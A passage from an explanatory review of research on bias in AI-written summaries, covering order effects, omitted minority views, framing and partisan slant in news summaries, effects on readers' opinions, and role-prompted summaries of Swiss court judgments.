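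Researchers can isolate the effect of a document's position by giving a model the same documents in a different order. For *Input Order Shapes LLM Semantic Alignment in Multi-Document Summarization*, Ma (2025) grouped 120 American news articles about abortion in threes, with one article in favour of abortion rights, one neutral and one against, all of similar length. Gemini 2.5 Flash then summarized each group in all six possible orders. Ma told the model that the articles took different stances and asked for a neutral overview of 150 to 220 words that fairly represented all sides.

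The summaries resembled an article more closely when it came first. An article in favour of abortion rights had a BERTScore 0.038 higher in first place than in second, and 0.028 higher than in third. For neutral articles both differences were just under 0.03, and for articles against abortion rights they were a little over 0.02. Scores in second and third place did not differ significantly. Every group contained one article of each stance, and each stance appeared in every position, so neither rarity nor political side can explain the advantage of coming first.

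It is less clear what the first article gained. Scores on ROUGE-L, which measures word overlap, and SummaC, which checks entailment, did not differ significantly after correction for the number of tests. Ma suggests that Gemini adopts the vocabulary and argument structure of whichever article comes first. If so, the summaries may include every point from the other two articles but use less of their wording. Counting the claims from each article that appeared in the summaries would have shown whether any were left out.

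Huang, Maab and Yamagishi (2026), in *When Bigger Isn't Better*, found that the order of the input articles did not significantly change any of their five fairness measures. They tested 13 open models from the Gemma 3, Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 families on groups of news articles. Each group covered one event and included left-leaning, centrist and right-leaning outlets. The study used one random order and three that controlled which articles came first.

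One of the models Huang and colleagues tested, Gemma 3 with 4 billion parameters, is the same size as the Gemma model that favoured late speakers in the European Parliament study. The results probably differ more because of the tests than because of the model. Cunningham and colleagues scored each speaker separately, and a typical debate had about 25 speeches for the summary to cover. Huang and colleagues mostly scored the summary as a whole, for instance by its mix of left, centre and right. If a model drops one left-leaning article from the middle and keeps another from the start, that mix hardly changes. Their groups of articles also came to less than 5,000 words.

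The same news study found that models under-represented centrist views and gave too much space to partisan ones. Order does not explain this, but the method of measurement might. Software classified each sentence of a summary as left, centre or right, while each article was given its publisher's rating. A summary that repeats a partisan quotation from a centrist newspaper will therefore look less centrist than its source. The models may also select partisan sentences more often because those sentences contain sharper claims. Larger models were not reliably fairer, and the medium-sized models in each family tended to do best.

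Ma's result implies that a summary of a lawsuit would slightly favour whichever side's documents come first, usually the claimant's. A user can easily check for this by running the summary again with the defence first.

### Separate summaries of the left and the right

A model might treat the two sides of a dispute more fairly if it had to summarize each one separately. Deas and McKeown (2024) tested a version of this in *Summarization of Opinionated Political Documents with Varied Perspectives*. They took 907 political controversies from The Flip Side, a publication that collects passages of left-wing and right-wing commentary and sums up each side in a sentence. For each issue, they gave a model about five passages from each side, without saying which side each passage came from, and asked it to write one sentence summarizing the left and another summarizing the right.

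The test used eleven models: three older summarizers (BART, T5 and Flan-T5), Mistral 7B, Mixtral 8x22B, two sizes of Vicuna, three Llama 3 models and GPT-4o. Left-wing and right-wing passages alternated where possible, and every model did the task twice, once with each side first. Because the two sides had roughly equal numbers of passages and balanced positions, neither was rare or badly placed in the input.

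Six political science students rated summaries written by three of the models and by The Flip Side on a scale from 1 (no match with the passages) to 4 (a complete match).

| What the students rated | The Flip Side | Mistral 7B | Mixtral 8x22B | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Position for or against | 2.9 | 2.4 | 3.0 | 3.2 |
| Subject of the opinion | 3.2 | 3.2 | 3.4 | 3.5 |
| Strength of the opinion | 2.9 | 2.5 | 3.0 | 3.2 |
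| Agreement within the side | 2.9 | 2.5 | 3.0 | 3.2 |
| Reasons given | 1.8 | 1.9 | 2.6 | 2.9 |

GPT-4o scored higher than the human writers on every question, though its sentences were about twice as long, which gave it more room to give reasons. The ratings for left and right summaries did not differ significantly. But five of the six students described themselves as liberal to some degree, and the sixth as moderate. A conservative might have noticed distortions of right-wing views that they missed.

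The weaker models made the more basic mistake of drawing on the wrong side. T5, Flan-T5 and Mistral 7B took about as much wording from left-wing passages as from right-wing ones, whichever side they were supposed to summarize. BART took more from the right-wing passages even when summarizing the left. The larger models mostly used the correct side. The equivalent error in a lawsuit would be to put the homeowner's complaint into the summary of the builder's case, which should be easier to avoid because court documents name the party that filed them.

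Even when a model picked the correct side, it did not draw equally on that side's passages. All eleven models took most from the first passage and less from later ones. This preference for earlier passages was weakest in GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B, but still stronger than in the human writers. Models also took somewhat more from longer passages, and less from passages with very few or very many emotionally charged words. Deas and McKeown suggest that the most and least emotional passages may express views far from the rest of their side. If so, the models may be avoiding rare views rather than strong language, but this experiment doesn't show which.

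Deas and McKeown's work also gives a reason to doubt the party result from the European Parliament. For most models, BERTScore was significantly higher for the left's summaries, while two automatic measures of faithfulness were significantly higher for the right's. In one pair of summaries with no noticeable errors, one of the faithfulness measures scored the left's summary 0.8 out of 100 and the right's 94.4. Deas and McKeown suspect that the scoring models are themselves politically biased. The Parliament study also used BERTScore, so some of its left-of-centre advantage may come from the metric rather than the summaries.

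### When one side outnumbers the other

An older experiment comes closest to separating the effect of a view's rarity from the effect of its political side. In *Bias in Opinion Summarisation from Pre-training to Adaptation*, Huang, Fayek and Zhang (2024) gave models sets of 20 political tweets that were evenly split between left and right, three quarters left-leaning, or three quarters right-leaning. They used nine versions of BART, T5 and GPT-2 from 2019 and 2020, so the results are now mainly of historical interest, but the design would still work for current models.

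Software split each summary into single opinions and labelled them left or right. The researchers' fairness score then reduces to a subtraction:

score = left-leaning share of the tweets − left-leaning share of the summary

A score of zero is fair by the share-of-the-record standard, and a negative score means the summary leans further left than the tweets. When three quarters of the tweets leaned left, 63% to 79% of the summary did, depending on the model. When three quarters leaned right, 40% to 55% of the summary did. The majority's share fell in every model when the majority leaned right, but fell much less or rose when it leaned left.

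A general tendency to give minorities extra space doesn't explain this result on its own, because it would have shrunk both majorities equally. A constant preference for the left doesn't either, because it would also have shown up in the evenly divided sets, where seven of the nine models gave the left 54% or less. The labelling software may be partly responsible, because it was trained on real tweets, and a summary in plain prose loses the slang and hashtags that could help mark a tweet as right-leaning.

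Further training on examples of tweet summaries usually pushed the models further left. After ordinary training, the base version of BART produced summaries that were 71% left-leaning from sets of tweets that were 75% right-leaning. Huang and colleagues found that the effect depended on the training method and the range of topics in the examples, so a developer who adapts a model to a new kind of document can unintentionally introduce a slant.

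In later models, as the tests of Coverage Parity showed, the direction of the slant depends on the kind of text.

### Unusual opinions among a thousand

Public consultations raise the problem of omitted rare views most directly, because officials may receive thousands of comments and read only a summary. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) tests how well 18 models, including GPT-5, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, write such summaries. The main benchmark has ten questions, with written opinions from 300 Americans on each. For two of the questions, the researchers collected another 1,000 opinions to study minority views. One question asked whether the Trump administration's tariff policy would have a positive or negative effect on the country, and the other asked how AI had changed the respondent's life.

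The researchers trained a small model on the judgments of 3,600 people, who each wrote an opinion and then judged a summary. The model scored from 0 to 1 how well a summary represented each opinion. Its scores correlated only moderately with human ratings (about 0.5), though better than those of any general-purpose model the researchers tried.

They defined a minority in two ways. First, they asked respondents whether their opinion differed from that of most people in the country, and counted everyone who said yes. Second, they looked for unusual texts. Software turned each opinion into an embedding and compared how closely other opinions clustered around it and around its nearest neighbours, separately for each stance on tariffs and each of eight topics in the answers about AI. The most isolated tenth counted as the minority. One respondent in this group welcomed tariffs for restarting conversations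 about race, and another used AI to help ferment kombucha.

| Minority | Gap on tariffs | Gap on AI |
|---|---|---|
| People who thought they were in the minority | up to 0.08 | about 0.02 |
| People with unusual texts | 0.03 | 0.04 |

The gap is how much lower the minority's average score was than everyone else's. For random groups of the same size, the gap was only 0.001 to 0.002, so group size does not explain the minority's lower score. On the ten benchmark questions, unusual texts scored about 0.036 lower on average, and the gap was similar for all 18 models. This difference is modest; the best and worst models were 0.07 apart on the average of the study's four ratings.

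The respondents who felt outnumbered and those with unusual ideas overlapped by less than 10%. Many who felt outnumbered had written something quite ordinary, often with phrases such as "I'm not sure". Most of those with unusual ideas did not think of themselves as a minority. An official who wants a summary to protect minority views therefore has to decide which group to protect.

The order of the opinions probably doesn't explain either gap. Summaries by GPT-5 mini and Qwen3 30B showed no consistent order effect with either 500 or 1,000 opinions. This doesn't contradict the European Parliament results, because the tasks are so different. A summary of 1,000 short opinions has to describe groups of people, and if an opinion in the middle resembles one near the start, the same sentence can represent both.

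Rarity best explains the gap for the unusual texts. The software compared people who took the same stance on tariffs, so a preference for one side can't account for it. It isn't clear that this gap is a fault, though. A one-page summary of 1,000 opinions has no room to mention kombucha, and under the share-of-the-record standard, a view held by one person in a thousand deserves almost no space. The case for including a rare view is stronger when the view contains a fact or argument that would change the decision, but the study does not measure that.

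The results for people who felt outnumbered are harder to interpret. These people may have leaned towards one side on tariffs, so the gap could reflect a preference about policy. They may also have written more vaguely, which would make their opinions harder to summarize and harder for the scoring model to match.

### Tests on newer models

The newest models in these summarization experiments date from 2025, and nobody appears to have repeated the European Parliament study, Ma's experiment or the deliberation study on newer models. The closest later evidence concerns a different task. In *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) tested eight models, including GPT-5.2 and DeepSeek-V4, on questions whose answer was in one of 20 documents. They placed that document in five positions. In English, the difference in accuracy between the best and worst positions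 was 2.1 percentage points for GPT-5.2, 2.7 for DeepSeek-V4 and 6.8 for the smallest model, Qwen3 1.7B. In Arabic, the difference for DeepSeek-V4 was 6.2 points.

These results suggest that large recent models can find a fact almost anywhere in a moderately long input, at least in English. Summarizing also requires choosing which facts are worth including. A model that can find the builder's explanation about the skylight when asked for it may still leave it out of a summary.

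Some developers address this problem in the system's design. *Who Speaks Matters* (2026) describes a tool for Italian parliamentary debates whose summaries are meant to include every parliamentary group, so that frequent speakers do not crowd out the rest. Automatic scores measure how well the summaries cover and balance the groups. This rule protects a group whose views are rare, badly placed in the debate or disfavoured, but a member who disagrees with her own group could still be left out.

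## Experiments on framing in news summaries

Most experiments on framing use news articles because outlets with opposing politics often report the same event in different words, which researchers can compare.

### The four parts of a frame

In his 1993 essay, Entman argued that framing promotes a particular definition of a problem, an explanation of its cause, a moral judgment or a remedy. A single sentence can do several of these things, though many sentences do none. His example of framing was American news coverage during the Cold War, which presented certain foreign civil wars as problems, blamed communist rebels, condemned them as atheistic aggressors and favoured American support for the other side.

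Each part of the framing can change while the facts stay the same. Suppose a homeowner and a builder agree that the work finished nine weeks late, she changed the design twice, and she has not paid the last £9,000. She wants compensation, and he wants to be paid.

| Part of the frame | Wording that favours the homeowner | Wording that favours the builder |
|---|---|---|
| Problem | The dispute concerns an extension that finished nine weeks late. | The dispute concerns an unpaid instalment of £9,000. |
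| Cause | The builder finished nine weeks late. | The work finished nine weeks late after the homeowner changed the design twice. |
| Judgment | The builder kept the homeowner waiting for nine extra weeks. | The homeowner has kept £9,000 back from the builder. |
| Remedy | She is asking the court for compensation. | He is asking the court to make her pay for his work. |

All eight sentences are true. The word "after" means only that the delay followed the changes, but most readers will conclude that the changes caused it.

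News headlines differ in the same ways. *NeuS* (Lee, Bang and colleagues, 2022) compares headlines about a fatal shooting in Portland. The left-leaning one calls the gunman a "suspect" and the dead man a "right-wing protester", while the right-leaning one calls them an "Antifa-supporting gunman" and a "victim". The paper calls this lexical bias, and uses the term informational bias for extra material that changes the impression an event makes. For example, a left-leaning headline about Donald Trump's attack on the "fake news media" added that CNN had just received another suspected bomb.

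### How often the framing changes

The simplest way to measure framing is by tone. In *Quantifying Cognitive Bias Induction in LLM-Generated Content*, Alessa, Somane and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o mini label each original text and each summary as positive, neutral or negative. They counted a change of framing whenever the two labels differed. An earlier version of the study, *How Much Content Do LLMs Generate That Induces Cognitive Bias in Users?* (2025), gives results by model for 1,000 Amazon reviews of electronics and 1,000 interviews from the American broadcasters NPR and CNN.

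| Model | Reviews: tone changed | Interviews: tone changed | Interviews: neutral to negative | Interviews: negative to neutral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 16.0% | 24.8% | 8.6% | 11.2% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 14.9% | 22.1% | 7.7% | 9.9% |
| Llama 3 8B | 14.5% | 21.9% | 8.0% | 8.9% |
| Phi-3 mini | 34.5% | 26.2% | 7.3% | 13.1% |

When summaries of the reviews changed the tone, they usually made it less positive. Phi-3 mini, a small model, turned 21% of the reviews from positive to neutral, compared with 6% to 7% for the other three models. In the interviews, the tone shifted in both directions. More than a fifth of Llama 3 8B's interview summaries changed the tone, but the shifts nearly cancelled out. An average would hide such shifts, and Coverage Parity can hide them too.

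Some of these changes may be errors by the judge, GPT-4o mini, whose labels matched customers' star ratings 92% of the time in a test on 500 reviews. If it mislabelled 8% of all texts at random, a review and a perfectly faithful summary would get different labels about 15% of the time (1 − 0.92²), which is roughly the rate of change published for three of the four models. The errors are probably not random, since a review that is hard to classify tends to have a summary that is hard to classify in the same way. Errors therefore probably cause different labels less than 15% of the time, but the true rate of change in the reviews could still be well below the published one.

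A change of label between a source and its summary isn't always a fault. In one of the study's examples, a customer likes a tablet's apps and looks, complains about its storage, speakers and battery, and decides to return it. GPT-3.5's summary includes some of the praise, most of the complaints and the decision to return the tablet. The judge labelled the review neutral and the summary negative, but the summary reasonably reflects the customer's opinion.

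Alessa and colleagues also measured primacy, the tendency to favour the start of a text. They cut each text into thirds and used embeddings to compare each third with the summary. They counted a summary as biased if its similarity to the first third exceeded its similarity to the middle third by more than 0.05. This happened in 4% to 6% of the interviews and 5% to 8% of the reviews. An interviewer may well raise the main topic first, so some of these summaries may have favoured the first third only because the important material was there.

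The published version adds Qwen3 4B and Gemma 3 27B. Across all the models, Alessa and colleagues report a change of tone in 26.4% of summaries and primacy in 10.1%. No model in the study is newer than 2025.

Tone covers only part of Entman's definition. A summary can shift the blame for a delay from the builder to the homeowner while staying equally negative. In *Frame In, Frame Out*, Pastorino and Moosavi (2025) checked more broadly whether a summary presents the event through an identifiable interpretation, for instance by assigning responsibility or using evaluative words. In their example, a person's summary reports that burgers and sausages in South Africa contained donkey, water buffalo and goat meat, while a model's summary of the same article describes a "growing scandal".

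They examined 15,499 summaries of BBC articles by 27 systems, from older ones such as BART and T5 to GPT-4, Claude and Llama models of 2024 or earlier. Three GPT models voted on whether each summary was framed. Experts checked 320 of the votes and found framing in 77.8% of the summaries that the models had marked as framed, and in 16.3% of the rest. Pastorino and Moosavi used these figures to correct the totals. If the models marked a share v of a system's summaries as framed, the corrected rate is:

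framing rate = 0.778v + 0.163(1 − v)

The rate for human-written summaries was about 53% in political news and 31% in health and science. Nearly all the larger models exceeded the human rate in political news, and many did so in health and science. The smaller models often fell below it, partly because their summaries were too poor to convey any interpretation.

The formula can't give a rate below 16.3%, even for a system whose summaries the models never marked. It also assumes that the models misjudge human-written and machine-written summaries equally often, although the experts checked only the machine-written ones. Length could also explain part of the result, because framed summaries averaged 147 words and unframed ones 83. The test does not distinguish a frame that a model added from one it copied from the article, or show whom the frame favoured.

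### Which party the framing favours

Vijay, Priyanshu and KhudaBukhsh (2025), in *When Neutral Summaries Are Not That Neutral*, tried to measure which party benefits. They collected 20,344 American news articles on five contested issues and had four models from 2023 (LLaMA 7B, Mistral 7B, Vicuna 7B and PaLM 2) summarize each article three times: once neutrally, once from a Democratic viewpoint and once from a Republican one. They then trained software to tell the neutral summaries from the partisan ones, and calculated:

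Polarization Index = success at telling Democratic from neutral − success at telling Republican from neutral

A negative index means that the neutral summaries are harder to distinguish from the Democratic ones than from the Republican ones. For example, if the software succeeded 86.4% of the time with the Democratic summaries and 90% with the Republican ones, the index would be −3.6 points.

| Issue | Average | Largest difference |
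|---|---|---|
| Abortion | −2.8 | −4.3 |
| Gun control and gun rights | −3.6 | −9.5 |
| Healthcare | −3.1 | −6.1 |
| Immigration | −2.6 | −5.7 |
| LGBTQ+ rights | −2.1 | −3.0 |

Vijay and colleagues conclude that the models favour Democratic perspectives. The differences are consistent but small, and they are measured against partisan summaries written by the models themselves. If a model's Republican summaries were exaggerated and its Democratic ones restrained, the index would be negative even if the neutral summaries were fair.

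The paper's example is more troubling than the averages. A model asked for a neutral summary of an article about hoax shooting calls to schools in New Mexico wrote of an urgent need for stricter gun laws, in almost the same words as its Democratic version of the summary. In Entman's terms, the neutral summary recommends a remedy. If the article quoted someone who called for such laws, the summary should have attributed the view to that person.

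The study also found that the four models used similar political vocabulary, with an overlap between models of 55% in their Democratic summaries and 52% in their Republican ones. On healthcare, for instance, the models repeatedly used "affordable care" for one party and "personal responsibility" for the other. A user who checks one model's summary against another's may therefore get a less independent opinion than it seems.

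*Characterizing Political Bias in Automatic Summaries* (Zhou and Tan, 2023) used a cleaner test, swapping Trump's name for Biden's, and found that the models it tested, from 2019 and 2020, linked the word "administration" more strongly to Biden. Writing "the Biden administration cut the budget" but "Trump cut the budget" would make Trump seem more personally responsible than Biden for the same act.

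The newest evidence is more favourable. *AI-Powered Browsers Are Broadly Accurate News Summarizers That Reduce Political Bias* (2026) compares summaries produced by AI web browsers with their source articles and finds that the summaries were less slanted overall. About 35% of 752 articles that favoured the Democrats got a more neutral summary, as did 33% of 2,136 articles that opposed them.

The tools treated Republicans less evenly. On every topic, they gave neutral summaries to articles that favoured Republicans more often than to articles that opposed them. For example, if a tool neutralized 40 of 100 favourable articles and 30 of 100 hostile ones, a reader would see 60 favourable summaries and 70 hostile ones, even though no summary was more slanted than its source.

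### Whether an expert's summary is neutral

Training or testing a neutral summarizer requires examples of neutral summaries. Lee and colleagues took theirs from AllSides, a website that shows left-leaning, centrist and right-leaning articles about the same event and a short roundup by its own experts. They collected 3,564 sets of articles and treated each set's roundup as its neutral summary.

Lee and colleagues measure framing bias with a dictionary that rates words from 0 to 1 for pleasantness (valence) and intensity (arousal). They exclude any word in the summary that also appears in the roundup, then add up the arousal scores of the remaining words that are clearly pleasant (valence above 0.65) or clearly unpleasant (below 0.35). *Tracing Partisan Bias to Its Emotional Fingerprints* (2025), a later study that also compares its output with expert-written summaries, gives ratings for words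 in "desperately needed momentum", a phrase about Joe Biden's agenda. "Desperately" has a valence of 0.083 and an arousal of 0.84, and "momentum" has 0.66 and 0.75. By Lee and colleagues' method, the two words would add 1.59 to a summary's score if neither appeared in the roundup.

The source articles scored 10.40 on average. Even BART, an ordinary summarizer, reduced this to 3.32, and a version that Lee and colleagues trained on the roundups reached 2.53. Two models built to combine several articles did much worse, at 7.51 and 8.61, apparently because they invented political content. One made up a tweet in which Trump accused the "fake news media" of working overtime.

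In a check on 50 pairs of summaries, human judges agreed with the measure 80% of the time about which summary was more biased. The judges came from outside the United States and considered themselves unbiased about its political parties. This was a sensible precaution, but they might miss an omission that would be obvious to an American partisan.

One of the paper's examples shows how hard it is to write a neutral target. In 2019, House Democrats requested documents from 81 people and organizations close to Trump. The left-leaning article described an investigation into "possible obstruction of justice", and the right-leaning one called it another attack by Democrats whose earlier investigation had found nothing. The roundup mentions the possible obstruction but omits the complaint about the earlier investigation. An editor could defend that choice because the investigation is about possible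 obstruction, while the complaint is a partisan's opinion of the investigation. But a Trump supporter could fairly reply that the roundup includes an accusation and leaves out the response to it.

The measure can't detect this problem, because it treats the roundup as neutral by definition. Lee and colleagues ignore words that appear in the roundup because, in their example, some events really are riots, so the word "riot" alone doesn't show bias. But if one side says "riot", the other says "protest" and the roundup adopts "riot", a summarizer can repeat it without penalty. The measure also doesn't penalize a summary that leaves out one side but uses calm language.

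A model that learned to remove what Lee and colleagues treat as extra information could also remove one side's reply to an accusation. When news broke that Trump had held back military aid to Ukraine before calling its president, a right-leaning headline reported his administration's claim that it had concerns about corruption. Lee and colleagues class this claim as speculative information that adds bias, but it was also the administration's answer to an implied accusation.

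Lee and colleagues accept that no one can guarantee journalists' judgments are free of bias, and they recommend showing automatic summaries alongside the original articles. An AllSides roundup is probably less slanted than most partisan articles, so it is a reasonable example to learn from. But it is a poor final standard, especially because a midpoint between left and right can create false balance when one side has its facts wrong.

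### When neutral wording misreports a partisan

The right-leaning article about the document requests said that Democrats were "desperate to take down" the president. A summarizer could soften this to "some critics questioned the need for another investigation". That sentence would score well for neutrality, but it misreports the writer, who accused the Democrats of bad motives rather than inefficiency. Anyone reading only the summary would misunderstand what the two sides disagreed about.

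The results of the browser audit have the same problem. A more neutral summary is an improvement on a news report with a few loaded adjectives, but it conceals the main point of an opinion column that attacks a party. *News is More than a Collection of Facts* (2025) argues that journalists use morally charged words to express judgments about events and people, and it proposes a method that preserves more of these words in summaries without making the summaries worse overall.

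*Can AI Debias the News?* (2026) reports an experiment in which OpenAI's o3-mini softened the headlines and subheadings of opinion pieces from MSNBC, a left-leaning American news channel. Raters found the new versions less biased and mostly thought the meaning was the same, but they noted a change in the factual claims in 24% of their judgments. The paper describes this as "only" 24%. That may be acceptable for a headline, but a summary of a lawsuit would be unusable if a quarter of its softened statements changed the facts.

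It is usually best to separate the summarizer's own wording from the parties'. The summary can describe events in neutral language and attribute accusations to whoever made them, as in "the homeowner accuses the builder of abandoning the job". Sometimes the exact word is essential. If the homeowner told the neighbours that the builder was a "crook" and he sued her for defamation, a summary that said she had "criticized" him would leave out what the case was about. Lee and colleagues' measure would count "crook" against a summary even inside a quotation.

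Quotations need checking. In *Fair or Framed?*, seven models wrote news articles from collections of political statements. Between 33% and 38% of the quotations reversed the speaker's position, even though the instructions prohibited distortion. Writing an article differs from summarizing a record, but the error would be just as serious in a summary. Software can easily check whether quoted words appear in the record, but checking whether they are attributed to the right person is harder.

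Keeping both sides' strongest language may also make a summary seem biased. In *When AI Rewrites the News*, Khatiwada, Pappu and colleagues (2026) had language models rewrite political news articles in a neutral or an extreme tone, with balanced or one-sided content. Forty-five Americans read each of the four versions. Balanced articles seemed more biased to them when the tone was extreme, perhaps because the opposing arguments were so forceful. The paper's abstract emphasizes the harm from extreme tone, but its introduction says that tone had little effect and one-sidedness mattered more. With groups this small, either could be true.

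### Whether slanted summaries change readers' minds

Framing matters most if it changes what readers decide. *How latent and prompting biases in AI-generated historical narratives influence opinions* (Shu, Karell and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which 1,912 Americans read summaries of the 1919 Seattle general strike and the 1968 student protests that led to the creation of ethnic studies departments. The summaries came from Wikipedia or from GPT-4o, which wrote default, liberal and conservative versions. All were factually accurate. Readers then answered questions on related issues, such as whether strikes are appropriate, and the researchers scored their answers from 1 (extremely conservative) to 5 (extremely liberal).

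| Summary | Average opinion | Difference from Wikipedia, in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 3.47 | – |
| GPT-4o, default | 3.57 | 0.14 |
| GPT-4o, liberal | 3.67 | 0.28 |
| GPT-4o, conservative | 3.36 | −0.13 |

The default summaries moved opinion about half as far as the deliberately liberal ones. This is a small effect for one reader, but it came from two short texts with no false statements. This result is the least certain of the three because, when Shu and colleagues looked at liberals, moderates and conservatives separately, the default summaries had no significant effect on any group, whereas the liberal ones shifted opinion in all three. Since Wikipedia has its own framing, the experiment shows that the two sources differ but not which is fairer.

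*AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes* (Xu, Dash and colleagues, 2025) tested a stronger slant by showing 2,004 people mock search results on four debated health topics. Some pages had an AI summary that emphasized benefits, some had one that emphasized harms, and a control group saw no summary. The table gives the difference from the control group in standard deviations.

| Outcome | Summary of benefits | Summary of harms |
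|---|---|---|
| Attitude to the issue | 0.25 | −0.27 |
| Intention to act | 0.09 (not significant) | −0.21 |
| Support for a policy | 0.04 (not significant) | −0.23 |

Readers of the two kinds of summary ended up about half a standard deviation apart in their attitudes. Xu and colleagues report that summaries influenced attitudes, intentions and policy support, but only the summaries of harms had a significant effect on the last two. However, the difference between the two kinds was too uncertain to show that summaries of harms persuade better. Moving the summary of harms from the middle of the page to the top strengthened its effect on attitudes.

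The summaries of benefits more easily swayed people who knew less about an issue and people who trusted AI more. Someone who reads a summary because they have no time to read the record is likely to know less about the issue, and may also trust AI more.

The largest effect comes from Alessa and colleagues' published study. According to UC San Diego's *How Much Does Chatbot Bias Influence Users?*, 70 people read either product reviews or AI summaries of them. Those who read summaries said they would buy the product in 84% of cases, compared with 52% for those who read the original reviews. This is a difference of 32 percentage points, or a relative increase of about 62%, although the university describes it as "32% more likely". The researchers deliberately chose summaries that drastically changed the tone, for example from negative to positive, so a typical summary would have a smaller effect.

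## Tests on legal documents and the effect of who is asking

A defence lawyer who asks for a summary of a judgment usually wants to know what will help a client, while a judge wants to know what the court decided and why. A role prompt, which tells the model whom it is writing for or as, can produce either kind of summary from the same judgment. A summary written for one side may serve that side well but will mislead anyone who later takes it for a neutral account.

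### The same judgment summarized for different lawyers

*Modeling Motivated Reasoning in Law* (Cho, Hoyle and Hermstrüwer, 2025) tested role prompts on 200 decisions of the Swiss Federal Supreme Court, half in criminal law and half in private law. OpenAI's o1 and Meta's Llama 3.3 70B summarized each decision four times, in German. In criminal cases, the models wrote once each as a judge, a prosecutor and a defence lawyer, and once with no role. In private law cases, lawyers for the two parties replaced the prosecutor and the defence lawyer. The paper calls these parties the plaintiff and the respondent, but "appellant" is more accurate than "plaintiff" because the German prompts refer to the party who brought the appeal, who may not have started the lawsuit.

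The prompts varied the instructions as well as the role. With no role, the model only had to summarize the judgment. The judge's prompt mentioned a duty to be impartial, and the model had to give the facts, then the legal arguments. The prosecutor's prompt was similar but mentioned the duty under Swiss law to consider both incriminating and exculpatory facts. For the defence lawyer, the model had to give the arguments that would help a client in a similar position, then the facts supporting them, and answer the prosecution's likely counterarguments. The prompts for lawyers in private law had the same instructions.

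A model that follows the lawyers' prompts should leave out some unhelpful facts, because the prompts ask for helpful ones. The experiment therefore can't separate the effect of the user's role from the effect of asking for one-sided material. A prompt that said only "I am a defence lawyer, please summarize this judgment" would have tested the role alone.

Cho and colleagues measured the slant in four steps:

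1. A language model lists the legally relevant facts in the judgment.
2. It labels each fact as favourable, unfavourable or neutral for one party, which is the defendant in criminal cases and the appellant in private law.
3. It checks whether the meaning of each fact appears in the summary, even in different words.
4. Software calculates the share of all the facts that the summary keeps, and a favourability score.

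The score is a subtraction:

favourability score = share of favourable facts kept − share of unfavourable facts kept

Suppose a judgment contains 20 facts that help the defendant and 20 that hurt him. A summary that keeps 12 of the helpful facts and 11 of the harmful ones scores 60% − 55%, or 5 percentage points. The researchers did the same for the court's legal reasoning. They used two evaluators, GPT-4o and a version of DeepSeek-R1, to reduce the influence of any one model.

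Summaries for lawyers kept a smaller share of the facts than summaries for judges or those where the prompt gave no role. Yet in criminal cases, o1's summaries for defence lawyers were longer, averaging 670 words compared with 380 for judges and 337 with no role. The extra words probably went to argument, which the prompt asked for.

The evidence that the lawyers' summaries selected facts in their own side's favour is much weaker. The table gives the favourability scores for facts, in percentage points, and includes human-written summaries from Swissblawg, a Swiss law blog. A positive score favours the defendant or the appellant. The ± figures are standard deviations across variants of the test, not margins of error.

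| Summary | Criminal, GPT-4o | Criminal, DeepSeek | Private, GPT-4o | Private, DeepSeek |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No role | 4.7 ± 5.5 | 4.8 ± 8.2 | 3.2 ± 1.3 | −4.0 ± 1.8 |
| Judge | 2.6 ± 2.2 | 3.0 ± 3.4 | 2.1 ± 4.4 | 1.3 ± 7.0 |
| Prosecutor | 0.1 ± 1.3 | 1.9 ± 3.9 | – | – |
| Defence lawyer | 1.2 ± 2.2 | 4.1 ± 4.7 | – | – |
| Appellant's lawyer | – | – | 2.2 ± 1.8 | −1.9 ± 3.1 |
| Respondent's lawyer | – | – | 0.6 ± 1.8 | −4.4 ± 1.9 |
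| Swissblawg | 1.2 ± 3.3 | 4.1 ± 6.7 | 0.1 ± 3.6 | −4.6 ± 2.4 |

No score is as large as 5 points, and most are smaller than their spread. In private law, the two evaluators agree about which party the summaries favour only in the judge's row. In criminal law, the defence lawyer's summaries have the same average scores as the blog's and lower average scores than the summaries with no role.

Cho and colleagues note this last result and suggest that a plain summary may lean towards the party who seeks relief or faces charges. Both evaluators' results support this in criminal law, but only GPT-4o's do in private law. The researchers labelled each fact from only one party's standpoint, so they recommend measuring both sides in future.

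Some evidence supports the paper's main conclusion that the summaries shift with the role. Both evaluators rated the defence lawyer's facts 1 to 2 points more favourable to the defendant than the prosecutor's. They rated the appellant's lawyer's facts 2 to 3 points more favourable to the appellant than the respondent's lawyer's. The gap is larger for legal reasoning in criminal cases, at about 7 points with either evaluator. Defence summaries scored −2.5 and −3.6, and prosecutors' summaries scored −9.3 and −10.5. All the reasoning scores are negative, perhaps partly because the prosecution won 57% of these cases and a judgment mostly explains why the loser lost.

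On reasoning, the prosecutor's summaries also differed more from the plain ones, by about 5 points compared with 2 for the defence lawyer's, even though the prosecutor's prompt referred to exculpatory facts and contained no request for arguments that help the prosecution. The spread of these scores is also around 5 points, so the result needs repeating.

An earlier check in the same study is less convincing. OpenAI's o3-mini compared o1's summaries with the blog's and scored their bias from 0 to 10, based on what they left out. Summaries for a judge averaged about 6.5, and those for the three kinds of lawyers scored about half a point higher. But the prompt described the blog's summary as neutral and the other as "tailored to support" a named role, so o3-mini was in effect told which one was biased.

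Three people with Swiss legal training then read summaries of ten cases, five from each area of law, and saw a much stronger slant. They judged all of o1's defence summaries favourable to the defence, compared with fewer than 20% of its prosecutor summaries. This contrast is hard to dismiss, even with only five criminal cases, and suggests that most of the slant lies in how the summaries argue and word their points, which a count of included facts can't measure. The lawyers' summaries also shared fewer pairs of adjacent words with the judgment than the judge's and prosecutor's summaries did, so they reworded more of it.

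The readers' ratings of how many key facts each summary included are less reliable. Their agreement was 0.61 on a scale where 1 is perfect, but the 95% confidence interval runs from −0.22 to 0.90, so the data are compatible with no agreement. The interval for ratings of legal reasoning is just as wide.

One of the paper's sample cases shows what models can leave out even without a partisan prompt. A Serbian man stayed in Switzerland after his residence permit expired. He said he could not leave in time because his passport renewal was delayed. The authorities deported him, later convicted him and announced the conviction in an official gazette. He returned more than four years afterwards, went straight to prison, and asked for a new chance to object. The court refused because he should have expected a ruling, but it conceded that the authorities could have advised him to leave an address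 for documents, and that this would have been desirable.

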